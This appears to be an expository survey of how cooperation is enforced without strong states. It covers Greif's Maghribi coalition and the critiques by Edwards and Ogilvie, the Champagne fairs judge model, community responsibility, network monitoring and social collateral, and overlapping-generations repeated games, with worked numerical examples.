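Money works best when people trade on the spot, but a medieval merchant who shipped pepper across the Mediterranean needed an agent at the other end to sell it and send back the proceeds. For months, that agent could steal the money or lie about the price. Economists have described three institutions that could have deterred such cheating without a strong state, but historians dispute much of the evidence for them.

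### Why nobody hires a cheat

The first example comes from the letters of the Maghribis, eleventh-century Jewish traders with roots in North Africa who left their old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, concluded that they formed a "coalition" whose members hired one another as overseas agents, shared news about agents by letter, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

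In the model in Greif (1993), *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, a merchant has a reason to join the boycott of a capable agent even if that agent has only ever cheated somebody else. Such an agent has less to lose, so keeping him honest costs more.

Suppose an agent could steal 100 dinars and would lose his job if he did. His discount factor is 0.9. Each period, his job has a 20 percent chance of ending for outside reasons, such as the merchant's bankruptcy, and an agent with a clean record who is out of work has a 50 percent chance of finding a new job. Let W be his wage, V the value of having a job, and U the value of looking for one with a clean record:

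V = W + 0.9(0.8V + 0.2U)

U = 0.5V + 0.5 × 0.9U

If nobody hires thieves, an agent who steals gets 100 and nothing afterwards. He is honest if V is at least 100, which requires a wage of about 12.

Suppose one merchant ignores the boycott and hires a past cheat. When this job ends, nobody else will hire the cheat, so V = W + 0.9 × 0.8V, and the merchant must pay him a wage of 28 to keep him honest. The merchant therefore prefers an agent with a clean record, even if the past cheat is just as able and as honest by nature, so the group doesn't have to punish merchants who break the boycott.

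The boycott depends on merchants expecting one another to take part. If they ignored one another's disputes, an agent who cheated could find his next job as easily as an honest one, and every agent would need a wage of 64 to stay honest. Since no merchant would then have a reason to avoid past cheats, this is also an equilibrium. Greif thinks twelfth-century Genoa was closer to it, and that Genoese merchants relied more on courts and on their own dealings with each agent.

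According to Greif's *The Maghribi traders* (2012), about 75 percent of Maghribi agency relations were "formal friendships", in which traders sold goods for each other without pay. An agent who cheated would risk losing the services of his own agents. Harbord's *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (2006) reworks the model to include imperfect information and these exchanges of favors.

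### A judge without police

Letters may be enough to keep a close group informed, but a large fair brings together people who know little about one another. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) ask how a judge with no power to make anyone obey could help there. Their model draws on the Champagne fairs, a center of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and on the Law Merchant, the commercial rules that merchants are said to have developed on their own.

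The traders play the prisoner's dilemma, never meet the same partner twice, and see only their own trades. The matching also ensures that nothing they do can affect their future partners, even indirectly, so contagion can't deter cheating. If everyone could see what a partner did last time, one period of punishment would be enough to deter patient traders, under the same conditions as in Dal Bó's model of labels. But in this model, a trader must pay a judge for information.

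| Step | What happens | Why the trader or judge does it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Each trader pays Q to ask whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. | Someone who doesn't ask can't appeal later, and the partner will cheat him. |
| Trade | Both cooperate if both asked and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise both defect. | Paying damages would cost a cheater at least the g he gained. |
| Appeal | A victim can complain to the judge at a cost of C. | The damages cover this cost. |
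| Award | The judge orders the cheater to pay damages J. | The basic model assumes an honest judge who can find out the truth. |
| Payment | The cheater pays, which costs him f(J), or refuses. | Paying costs less than losing all future trade. |
| Record | The judge permanently records any unpaid judgment. | Later partners need to know whom to refuse. |

The cost f(J) can exceed J because a trader may have to sell land or move goods a long way to pay. All the steps work together if the judge can set damages so that

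max{g, f(C)} ≤ f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

Damages must be high enough to deter cheating and make an appeal worthwhile, but not so high that a cheater would rather give up trading than pay.

Suppose g = 1, Q = 0.2 and C = 0.5, and a cheater has to give up 2 for every 1 the victim receives. The system then works if δ is at least 0.56, compared with 0.5 if everyone could see accurate labels for free. If appealing cost 1 instead of 0.5, δ would have to be at least 0.71. Nobody cheats or appeals in equilibrium, but traders are honest only because a victim would appeal. Traders still pay for queries, which lowers their average payoff from 1 to 0.8.

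Checking a partner's record helps deter cheating against everybody, so traders might leave it to others. The judge gives each trader a private reason to check by hearing appeals only from those who first asked him about their partner's record. This rule also lets him charge for his services when there are no disputes.

Merchants could already enforce contracts privately, so Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states eventually took over because they could do it more cheaply. A state that can seize property doesn't need traders to check each other's records.

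### When the judge can extort

A judge whose reports can end a trader's career might abuse that power. In an extension of the model, the judge can demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to falsely report an unpaid judgment against him.

Milgrom and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the trader refuses. He expects that if he pays once, the judge will demand as much as he can on every later visit, which would make future trade worthless to him. If he pays, he might as well cheat his partner today and never pay the damages. This brings him 1 + g − Q, minus the bribe. If he refuses and skips today's trade, he can earn 1 − Q in every later period. Even a tiny bribe isn't worth paying if

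1 + g − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The judge then makes no demands, because making one would only lose him his fee for the query. In the example above, this requires δ of at least 0.69. If δ is between 0.56 and 0.69, an honest judge could keep trade going, but a dishonest one could collect bribes.

This assumes that the judge is committed to carrying out his threat. If he isn't, the trader may be able to ignore it. Milgrom and colleagues think it is harder to stop a trader who really does have an unpaid judgment from paying the judge to hide it, and they don't solve this problem. A trader who did this could cheat again and share the profit with the judge.

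### Holding a town responsible

The judge cannot deter a merchant who never plans to return to the fair. Greif has described a third institution, the community responsibility system, that could deter even this merchant by making his home town liable for his debts.

Suppose a Florentine buys wool on credit in London, goes home and doesn't pay. London asks the court in Florence to make him pay. If the court refuses, London seizes goods from any Florentines it can find, and trade between the two cities may stop.

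The buyer may have no further business in London, but other Florentines do. If 20 of them trade there each period and each gains 1, Florence would lose 20δ/(1 − δ) by letting the trade end, or 180 when δ = 0.9. The court therefore has a strong reason to make the buyer settle a debt much smaller than that. The seller needs to know which town the buyer comes from, but he doesn't need to know the buyer's history or expect to see him again.

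Collective punishment usually works badly in large groups, but here the town can make the debtor himself pay. To do so, it needs a court that has power over its members and is willing to rule against them. If the two towns disagree about who is at fault, innocent merchants may lose their goods.

Towns did seize goods in this way. A twelfth-century royal charter allowed Londoners to take goods from a debtor's home town or county if he neither paid nor came to London to contest the debt. In 1275 the First Statute of Westminster stopped English towns from seizing one English person's goods for another's debt. Greif argues that the wider system declined partly because the growth of trade and towns made it easier for people to lie about where they came from.

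### What the Maghribi letters show

Greif's account of the Maghribis has drawn the most criticism. The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject it in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally.

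Much of the dispute concerns five cases in the letters. In one, people accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling money from a Maghribi elder. Abūn complained to a former business associate, "[you] are ashamed that my letters are reaching you", and wrote elsewhere that nobody would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie think the accusation was made in a court of law and that the damage to his reputation only supplemented legal sanctions. Greif replies that the word they read as "court", *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered.

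Whatever the word meant, the letters are good evidence that people shunned Abūn over a dispute that didn't involve them. They don't show that only Maghribis did so, or that the group had clear boundaries.

Another case is harder to assign to one side. Around 1040, Yaʿqūb, a trader in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yaḥyā of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people had turned against him and that his debtors were withholding payment. But Yaʿqūb had also appealed to a court several times and threatened to publicize the matter among Jewish communities "in east and west" if the court didn't act.

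Edwards and Ogilvie take this as evidence that courts could enforce agency agreements. They attribute the hostility to a separate legal claim and point out that the unpaid debts were owed to the estate of Yaḥyā's father. Greif thinks it was all one dispute and notes that the earlier appeals hadn't made Yaḥyā pay. Courts and gossip seem to have worked together in this case, which is compatible with Greif's view that courts helped to make cheating public.

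Greif also finds at most four court disputes about agency among Maghribis in all the sources his critics cite, and at most six court records of trade disputes in a collection of 745 documents. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the synagogue mainly kept papers in Hebrew script, so records from Muslim courts, written in Arabic, may be missing. Greif answers that many Arabic papers survive and that Jews still took most civil cases to Jewish courts.

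These counts can't settle the question. As Greif acknowledges, a court that deters cheating may hear few cases. Likewise, a boycott that deters cheating may rarely be used. Greif therefore compares the Maghribis with the Genoese, for whom his theory predicts different business practices.

Merchants can deter cheating by offering agents permanent jobs. In the wage example, permanent jobs would lower the required wage from 64 to 55 if merchants ignored one another's disputes, but only from about 12 to 10 under a boycott. Permanent firms should therefore be more attractive in places like Genoa. Greif reports that Italian families began to pool their capital in permanent firms in the thirteenth century, while Maghribi relatives usually kept separate accounts.

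| | Maghribis | Genoese |
|---|---|---|
| Traders who acted as both merchants and agents | 71% | 21% |
| Use of outsiders | About 2% of agents in Greif's sample were Muslims | Non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents, 1155–1164 |
| News about others in letters | About 15% of the content concerned other traders' behavior | Thousands of letters in one family's sixteenth-century archive, none telling outsiders the details of a deal |

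The differences fit Greif's theory, but the comparison is rough. The figures on outsiders measure different things, and the Genoese letters come from about five centuries later. Much of the evidence for medieval Genoa comes from notaries' registers, which naturally contain more contracts and less gossip than private letters do.

The historian Jessica Goldberg studied the same traders and took a position between the two sides. In *Making Reputation Work* (2011), she finds that the business community did use reputation to enforce agreements, but not in the way Greif proposed. Her book, Goldberg (2012), describes the merchants using both gossip and legal mechanisms. She also thinks that when traders wrote of "our associates", they meant a wider group of Arabic-speaking Jewish traders. Greif says his main argument would still hold for that group.

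Greif and his critics disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. Greif's web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* traces how his critics' position changed. In 2008 Edwards and Ogilvie called the legal system the main way of enforcing contracts, but by 2012 they thought the evidence too thin to judge its relative importance. Greif has always accepted that the Maghribis used courts. The two sides still disagree about how much the courts mattered and whether the Maghribis differed from European merchants.

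The model holds even if the coalition is open and the boycott incomplete. Suppose news spreads so unevenly that a cheat's chance of finding work each period falls only from 50 to 25 percent. A wage of 38 would then keep an agent with a clean record honest, compared with 64 if nobody responded to cheating. A merchant who knew an agent had cheated would have to pay him 46, so the merchant would still prefer someone with a clean record. A loose network of associates could therefore deter some cheating in the way Greif describes, with courts dealing with part of the rest.

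### Who judged at the fairs

The historical case for private judges is weaker. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Naked Capitalism (2015) says that the fairs had no private judges and that one of the public institutions supporting them was a dedicated law court.

Milgrom and colleagues had partly allowed for this. They wrote that the judge might be a local official, that a lord could appoint judges and tax transactions, and that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating. They acknowledged that merchants didn't have to query a judge before each contract. In their view, controls on entry served the same purpose, because a merchant who had not paid a judgment couldn't enter the fair.

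The equilibrium depends on whether the court can seize a cheater's property, not on whether a merchant or a count employs the judge. If the court can seize it, traders don't need to boycott him, and the model explains little. The model's logic still applies to merchants who have gone home and left nothing to seize. But if the critics are right, the fairs are poor evidence that international trade can flourish without public courts.

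Legal historians have also questioned the Law Merchant itself. In the usual account, summarized by Masten and Prufer (2014), customary rules arose spontaneously among merchants, and private judges with commercial experience applied them. In 2006 Stephen Sachs used the records of the English fair of St Ives to argue that merchants there were subject to the local lord's court and had no legal order of their own. Emily Kadens argued in 2012 that merchant customs were mostly local. Almendares (2025), in a review of *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes doubts that the Law Merchant ever existed as a legal code.

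The model requires only a judge whose records traders consult and whose rulings they can predict, not a uniform code. Without common rules or shared records, however, a merchant with an unpaid judgment at one fair could start again at another. Milgrom and colleagues admit that their model doesn't fully explain trade beyond a single center.

Community responsibility could fill this gap, since a town can pursue its own members when they come home. But Edwards and Ogilvie also reject the idea that merchant communities enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs. Even if they are right about Champagne, the English evidence shows that towns elsewhere held people liable for their neighbors' debts. The evidence doesn't show how much trade depended on this liability, or whether fear of losing goods to someone else's creditors kept some merchants at home.

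## Networks: enforcement when players see only their neighbors

A medieval merchant dealt with a few associates and heard about everyone else from them. Most people's dealings look more like this than like random matching. Economists model such dealings as a network whose links show who deals with whom or who can see whom. A person's place in the network then partly determines how honest they have to be.

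### Three villagers and a well

Ann, Bob and Carol live along a road, with Bob in the middle, and all three help maintain a well. Bob can see how hard the other two work, but they can see only his effort. Effort x lowers a villager's own payoff by x and gives each of the others a benefit f(x), which rises more slowly as x grows.

Suppose they use a version of contagion. Each puts in an agreed amount of effort until they see someone do less, and then stops forever. If Ann stops, Bob stops one period later and Carol two periods later. Ann saves her own effort from now on but loses the benefit of Bob's after one period and of Carol's after two. The most she is willing to contribute is the amount at which the saving equals the loss. For any fixed network, Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, writes this as

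x_i = Σ_(j≠i) δ^d(i,j) f(x_j),

where d(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path from player i to player j.

Take f(x) = √x and δ = 0.5, and let a be the effort of Ann and of Carol and b the effort of Bob. Then

a = 0.5√b + 0.25√a and b = √a,

which gives a = 0.65 and b = 0.81. Bob contributes more because both of the others would react to his shirking in the very next period.

| | Effort at the ends | Effort in the middle | Payoff at the ends | Payoff in the middle |
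|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, everyone benefits from everyone's effort | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| Line, people benefit only from their neighbors' effort | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| All three see one another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wolitzky proves that, in general, more central players are worse off than others when everyone shares the benefits and better off when only neighbors do. Roughly, a player is more central if more people are close to them and those people's own neighbors are also well placed.

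On a fixed network, no equilibrium gives a higher average effort for any player than contagion does. When observation is random and players don't know who saw whom, more elaborate strategies can do slightly better. In Wolitzky's example, they raise one player's effort from 0.25 to 0.2505. But contagion still gives the highest effort that can be achieved regardless of what players know about one another's observations.

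Letting players choose any level of effort also solves the problem that a player whose partner has cheated may not want to stop contributing in response. At the highest sustainable effort, players are only just willing to contribute, so they are willing to stop once somebody else has, as in Ellison's argument.

News of a defection must pass through players who have a stake in cooperation. In a correction to the theorem, Wolitzky (2014) gives the example of a line of three players in which the middle player neither benefits from the others' effort nor produces anything they value. He never contributes, so he can't signal a defection by stopping, and the two players at the ends can't cooperate.

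Adding a link never lowers anyone's highest sustainable effort. If Ann and Carol could see each other, all three would contribute 1, the amount that maximizes their total payoff. But Ann and Carol would each be slightly worse off than before, so they might prefer to stay unlinked. When people benefit only from their neighbors' effort, nobody gains by cutting a link.

In large groups, the shape of the network greatly affects how much people can be induced to contribute. Suppose 1,001 people form a ring, each seeing only their two neighbors, and δ = 0.9. With the same benefit function, each can be induced to contribute 324, while the efficient amount is 250,000. If everyone saw everyone, they could reach the efficient amount whenever δ was at least 0.5.

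### Why close groups enforce better

Each villager has a single level of effort that all their neighbors see, but a trader can be honest with one partner and cheat another. Ali and Miller (2013) study relationships like the trader's in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*. Linked pairs meet at random times and choose how much to put at stake, and nobody else sees what happens. In their main example, each partner earns s if both cooperate at stakes s, while a player who cheats an honest partner earns s + s².

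Suppose all future meetings with one partner are worth ten times as much as a single meeting today. Two people with no other partners can then cooperate at any stakes s up to 10, since a cheater gains s² and loses 10s. If each person had two partners and everyone saw everything, the limit would be 20.

Now suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all deal with one another, but each sees only their own meetings. If Ann cheats Bob, he cheats Carol when they next meet, and Carol then stops cooperating with Ann. Ann can profit further only if she meets Carol before Bob does. That possibility lowers the limit from 20 to 13.2, which is still better than 10.

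In a ring of six people, each person also has two partners, but news of Ann's cheating has to travel all the way around the ring to reach her other neighbor. The limit is only 10.3, so the six would do better as two separate triangles. If Bob and Carol never dealt with each other, the limit would be 10, because no news about Ann could get from one to the other. A network without loops does no better than separate pairs.

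Ali and Miller prove a general version of this. If nobody can have more than d partners, the best arrangement is separate cliques, which are groups of d + 1 people who all deal with one another. The result compares equilibria in which partners' behavior stays the same over time as long as nobody cheats. Balmaceda and Escobar (2013), in *Trust in Cohesive Communities*, also find that cliques are best, but their reason is that members' shared knowledge of what has happened helps them coordinate punishment.

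In Ali and Miller's model all partners are equally valuable, so members of a clique lose nothing by dealing only with each other. Real traders who did this might give up better deals elsewhere.

### When the cheater carries the news

Loops are useful because they let news about a player reach others without passing through that player. For the same reason, many results about networks require that the network stay connected when any one player is removed.

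Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave form a line in that order, and Bob cheats Ann. As in the example with tokens, the news can reach Carol and Dave only through Bob. He could tell Carol that Ann had cheated *him*, and Carol would have no way to check. If Ann and Dave are linked as well, the line becomes a ring and Ann can send her own account to Carol through Dave.

In 1998, Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala studied players who see only their neighbors' actions. They proved that a folk theorem holds for all possible payoffs if and only if the network has this property. On other networks, the theorem can still hold for particular payoffs.

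The condition matters most when the group wants to punish only the guilty person, because it must then know who that is. Contagion works without this information, so the three villagers could sustain effort on a line. Tokens can also replace the missing link.

### Why victims hide bad news

Somebody has to report the cheating, however well connected the network is. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that even the victim may prefer to keep it secret.

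In this version of the example, the same three traders talk before each deal. They can leave things out but can't invent anything. Anyone known to have cheated is shut out forever, while innocent players keep cooperating with each other. If the traders had to tell everything they knew, stakes could reach 20.

Suppose the traders try to cooperate at stakes of 13.2, and Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, both will shun Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only their own relationship to lose, so they must lower their stakes to 10, and the relationship is worth 110 to Bob. If he says nothing, Carol will trust him at stakes of 13.2, and he can earn 188 by cheating her.

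Bob therefore tells the truth only if the normal stakes are no higher than 10, which the pairs could have sustained without any gossip. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism never gives players more than separate pairs could achieve. Contagion does better among these three because it relies on Bob cheating Carol rather than being honest with her.

Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to report Ann's cheating. If Ann will eventually be readmitted, he can expect to deal with her again. If he cheats Carol, he will be shut out too, and may still be out when Ann returns. He therefore has more to lose than Carol's business, and will cooperate with her honestly at stakes above 10. In the equilibrium that Ali and Miller construct, innocent players don't lower their stakes when they hear that someone has cheated, so the victim loses nothing by reporting it.

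This construction needs at least four players who are patient enough or meet often enough. Each offender must also be forgiven at a separate random time. A shared amnesty like Ellison's would remove the benefit, because Bob would no longer risk missing Ann's return.

Another solution is to make the meetings themselves public. If Carol knew that Ann and Bob had met and could demand proof of what happened, Bob's silence would reveal that he was hiding something. Permanent ostracism would then work again. It would not work if Ann and Bob could prove only when they met, since both would claim that all had gone well.

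### Friendships that protect each other

Many of these punishments require people to end relationships they would rather keep. After someone cheats, the others may be tempted to agree on a milder response, and expecting this makes people less afraid to cheat.

In *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan (2012) look for networks of favors in which punishments survive such renegotiation and stay local. They assume that any two people interact too rarely to sustain favors by themselves.

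For example, suppose refusing a favor saves 1.5, while the future of each friendship is worth 1. A friendship in which someone refuses ends permanently. People then do favors only if refusing would lose them at least two friendships.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are all friends. If Ann refuses Bob a favor, she has only Carol left. One friendship isn't enough to keep her honest, so Carol can no longer rely on her either. Ann would lose 2 in all by refusing, so she does the favor. Bob and Carol can't agree to be lenient, because no smaller set of friendships among the three could last. If Carol also belongs to another group of three, with Dave and Erin, that group is unaffected.

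Other arrangements fail one test or the other:

- In a ring of four, one refusal ends every friendship, including those of the person opposite the offender, who had no dealings with him.
- If four people are all friends with one another, Ann can refuse Bob and the group can carry on as a ring, in which everyone still has two friends. Ann loses only 1, so she refuses.

The second case shows that a larger clique isn't always better when people can renegotiate.

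Jackson and colleagues find that in networks that pass both tests, any two people who exchange favors have a friend in common. They call such a link "supported". When everyone has the same costs and benefits, such a network is a "social quilt" of small cliques that overlap at single members and don't form larger loops.

In data on favors in 75 villages in rural India, Jackson and colleagues found high levels of support, as the theory predicts. But this is weak evidence that the threat of losing friends keeps people cooperating, because people also tend to meet through common friends, which would produce the same pattern.

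### Borrowing against a friendship

In *Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009), borrowers use friendships as collateral for loans. Suppose Ann wants to borrow Bob's car, and their friendship is worth 2. With only that friendship as collateral, Bob would lend her a car worth up to 2.

They also have a mutual friend, Carol, whose friendship is worth 3 to Ann and 4 to Bob. Carol can vouch for Ann. If Ann kept the car, she would pay Carol up to 3 to avoid losing her as a friend, and Carol would pass the money on to Bob to avoid losing him. This raises the limit to 5. A path through other people adds only as much as the least valuable friendship on it. In a larger network, the limit is the most water that could flow from borrower to lender if each friendship were a pipe with capacity equal to its value.

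Karlan and colleagues surveyed 299 households in two shantytowns in Lima, Peru. In 46 percent of these households, someone had borrowed from a friend, neighbor or relative in the past year, usually a small sum (76 soles on average, or about $23). They measured what a friendship was worth by how much time people spent together.

Borrowers tended to choose lenders they were strongly connected to. An additional strong path to a possible lender multiplied the chance of borrowing from that person by 2.7, and an additional medium-strength path multiplied it by 1.44. Weak paths made no clear difference. Paths through a common friend mattered about as much as direct ones.

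The weakest-link prediction is the most useful because other explanations don't imply it. If friends mattered mainly because they pass on information about borrowers, for example, the average strength of the two links should matter. Karlan and colleagues report strong evidence for the weakest link. In their statistical model, the difference between paths with one medium and one strong link and paths with two medium links was small (0.07) and insignificant.

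But this test isn't very precise. If the average mattered, the difference should have been about 0.32, and with a standard error of 0.27 the data can't rule that out. Karlan and colleagues also note that borrowing may itself lead people to spend more time together.

An experiment in two Lima shantytowns avoids the second problem. A microfinance agency required a cosigner for each loan and offered randomly chosen interest rates that depended on how close the borrower and cosigner were. According to J-PAL's *Valuing Trust in Shantytowns in Peru*, borrowers valued having a friend rather than a stranger as cosigner about as much as a 3 percent change in monthly interest.

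*Measuring Trust in Peruvian Shantytowns* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which a lending agency released some cosigners, chosen at random, from their responsibility after making the loans. Repayment fell if the released cosigner was a direct friend of the borrower, but not otherwise. So borrowers seem to repay partly because a friend would otherwise have to. The experiment doesn't show whether they fear losing the friendship or care about the friend.

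In the lending model, members of a clique with many common friends can trust each other with valuable things, such as the stones that New York diamond dealers exchange. A loose network is better in this model for advice or job tips, which require little trust, because it reaches more people.

### Leaving punishment to specialists

Most modern societies leave serious punishment to the police and the courts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) ask in *Sustaining Cooperation* when this works better than having everyone else withdraw cooperation. In their model, enforcers need a reason to punish, since punishing leaves them worse off too.

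In this version of the well example, all three people see everything and δ is lower, at 0.25. If all three work and any shirking ends cooperation forever, each contributes 0.25.

Now suppose Carol stops working and becomes the enforcer. She still benefits from the well, and each unit of effort she puts into punishment reduces the offender's payoff by 1. If Ann shirks, Carol punishes her once and everyone goes back to normal. If Carol fails to punish, Ann and Bob stop working for good. To prevent that, Carol is willing to put in effort up to the discounted value of their future work, and the threat of this punishment gets each of them to contribute 0.44.

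Using both punishments would remove Carol's reason to punish. If Ann's shirking also ended cooperation forever, Carol would have nothing left to protect. Ann and Bob would then have only each other's effort to lose, and would contribute just 0.06.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when everyone sees everything and enforcers can punish effectively enough, it is best for enforcers to punish an offender once and for cooperation then to resume. If enforcers are less effective, the group should add some community punishment, such as temporarily making offenders work harder or excluding them. In the example, enforcers who could reduce an offender's payoff by only 0.5 per unit of effort would get 0.11 from each worker by themselves, less than the 0.25 the three could manage without an enforcer.

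When players see only their own matches, having enforcers punish a shirker once still does better than pure contagion if enforcers are effective enough or players are patient enough. It is also safer when people make mistakes, because cooperation collapses only if someone shirks by accident and an enforcer then fails to respond.

The enforcers still depend on community enforcement. They punish violations because people would stop cooperating if they didn't, so people have to find out when an enforcer lets a violation go unpunished. The model leaves out enforcers who use force to rob the people they are supposed to protect, although Acemoglu and Wolitzky regard this as a similar problem of giving enforcers the right incentives.

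## Overlapping generations: cooperation when members come and go

Enforcers in their last week before retirement have little to fear from the people they serve, and the same is true of anyone who knows they are about to leave. In a fixed pair, a known last period prevents cooperation in every period. But members of a lasting group usually leave at different times, so no period is the last for everybody. Economists call this structure overlapping generations, although the "generations" may just be stages of a career.

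### A club of five

Suppose a club has five members, each of whom stays for five years. Every year the longest-serving member leaves and a newcomer joins. A member who works for the club gives up 3, and every member, including the worker, gains 1. If all five work, each earns 5 − 3 = 2. But a worker gets back only 1 of the 3, so in any single year each member would rather shirk.

Members in their fifth year have no future in the club and will shirk no matter what the others do, so the club excuses them. Everyone else has to work, and if one of them ever shirks, nobody works again. With four people working, each worker earns 4 − 3 = 1 and the fifth-year member earns 4.

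A fourth-year member who works earns 1 now and 4 next year. If she shirks, she gets 3 now from the other three workers but 0 next year. Working earns her 5 in total, compared with 3 for shirking, so she works even though she has only a year left.

| Year of membership | Total from now on if she works | Total if she shirks | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 3 | 0.64 |
| Second | 7 | 3 | 0.63 |
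| Third | 6 | 3 | 0.59 |
| Fourth | 5 | 3 | 0.50 |

The totals ignore discounting. The threat is credible because once the others have stopped working, a member who worked would give up 3 to gain 1. If the same five people had all joined and left together, their cooperation would unravel, as a fixed pair's would.

*Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer 1986) proposed overlapping games as a theory of organizations that outlive their members. It showed that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best. One possible reason is that newcomers have more to lose. In the club, without discounting, a first-year member would accept a task that lowered her payoff this year by up to 8, while a fourth-year member would accept a loss of only up to 5. If members are impatient, the order reverses, because the newcomer's reward is four years away.

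A club could also excuse its newcomers, but that would leave three workers and reduce what a member earns over five years from 8 to 6. In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle find a similar pattern in a public-goods game without discounting. For any equilibrium in which the young shirk, there is another, in which seniors shirk, that everyone would prefer before starting their career.

### Long lives and long overlaps

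The club falls short of full cooperation because one member in five is always shirking. The shortfall is smaller if membership changes slowly. Suppose members stay for 50 years and one leaves every ten years. Everybody then works, except that members may shirk in their final year. The prospect of that final year still gives the oldest member enough reason to work the year before. Members receive an average of 1.96 a year, compared with 1.6 in the original club and 2 if everyone always worked.

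Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem in which players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough, with nobody joining or leaving during an overlap. His proof ignores discounting, but he notes that the result also holds for δ close to 1. Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, proved versions with discounting. According to Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, one version first fixes a long enough lifespan and then requires enough patience, while the other chooses lifespan and patience together.

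Kandori's theorem places no conditions on the game, whereas folk theorems for fixed groups usually do. A common one is that players' payoffs can vary independently. If they can't, rewarding the people who carried out a punishment may also mean rewarding the offender. This is a problem in the club, where work benefits everyone equally. The members can solve it by stopping work after someone shirks and starting again once that person has left. The offender loses as much as if the club had collapsed for good, because she isn't there for the recovery. Newer members get most of their cooperation back, and an accidental lapse does no permanent damage.

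Players close to retirement need separate treatment. *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022) constructs an equilibrium in which the others give the oldest player the best possible outcome for several periods before he retires, and he loses this bonus if he deviates earlier. If a younger player deviates just before the oldest retires, the group waits until the oldest has left and then holds the deviator to a lower payoff.

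Morooka also shows that turnover can make outcomes possible that no fixed group could achieve. In a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and l = 0.5, two partners who live forever and do equally well can't average more than 1 each. With overlapping generations, every player can average nearly 1.67 if δ is close to 1 and lives are very long compared with how far ahead players look. The young gain at the expense of the old and bear their own losses much later, so far ahead that they hardly care about them when young. Kandori and Smith don't get this result because they let players become patient for a given length of life, so every year counts about the same.

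### What newcomers have to know

A newcomer who is supposed to help punish an old offense must know that it happened. The simplest setting for studying this is a chain of gifts from young to old, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1958. Each person decides when young whether to support the previous generation, and later depends on the next one. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, used these payoffs, in Dutch guilders:

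| | Successor gives | Successor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives** | 50 | 15 |
| **Refuses** | 70 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and l = 0.75, except that each person's payoff depends on the successor's choice, not the predecessor's. If everyone can see the whole past, the rule "give if all predecessors gave, otherwise refuse" can sustain giving.

Suppose instead that people see only what the last thousand people did. Ann's successor can't see the oldest choice that Ann sees, so that choice can't affect how he treats her. It doesn't affect what she gains from giving either, so she ignores it. Everyone else ignores the oldest choice they see for the same reason. The 999th most recent choice is then the oldest that could matter, and the same argument applies to it. Repeating the argument shows that nobody responds to any past choice, so nobody gives.

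Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, proved that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out such transfers in any pure-strategy equilibrium, where nobody randomizes. With randomization, people can sustain transfers while knowing very little. In the example, suppose each person sees only the predecessor's choice, gives if the predecessor gave, and tosses a coin if the predecessor refused. Giving then earns 50, and refusing earns 70 or 30 with equal probability, which also averages 50. Because everyone is indifferent between giving and refusing, nobody gains by breaking the rule, and in equilibrium everyone gives.

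This cooperation disappears if people differ slightly in how much they enjoy giving. Those who enjoy it a little will give and those who dislike it a little will refuse, whatever their predecessor did, so a gift brings its giver no reward. Bhaskar proved that, with such small private differences, the only outcome consistent with everyone being rational and expecting others to be rational is that no transfers occur. Takahashi's equilibria for first-order records also rely on indifference, but they concern players who live forever.

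The difficulty also arises outside gift-giving games. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, finds that cooperation is impossible in certain classes of games if newcomers can observe only recent history. Kandori's and Smith's theorems, by contrast, require long lives but assume that newcomers know what happened before they arrived.

### Learning the past from a predecessor

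Newcomers often learn about the past from the person they replace. *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies several families, or "dynasties", each with one active member at a time. Each member plays for one period and then sends a private message to their successor. Members care about their descendants' payoffs as a person who lived forever would care about their own future payoffs. If everyone could see the full history, the game would have the same equilibria as one between players who live forever.

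With only private messages, many more outcomes become possible, including some very bad ones. In a prisoner's dilemma among three or more players, a player who lives forever can guarantee a payoff of at least 0 by always defecting. Anderlini and colleagues prove that a dynasty can average less than 0 in a sequential equilibrium if its members care enough about their descendants.

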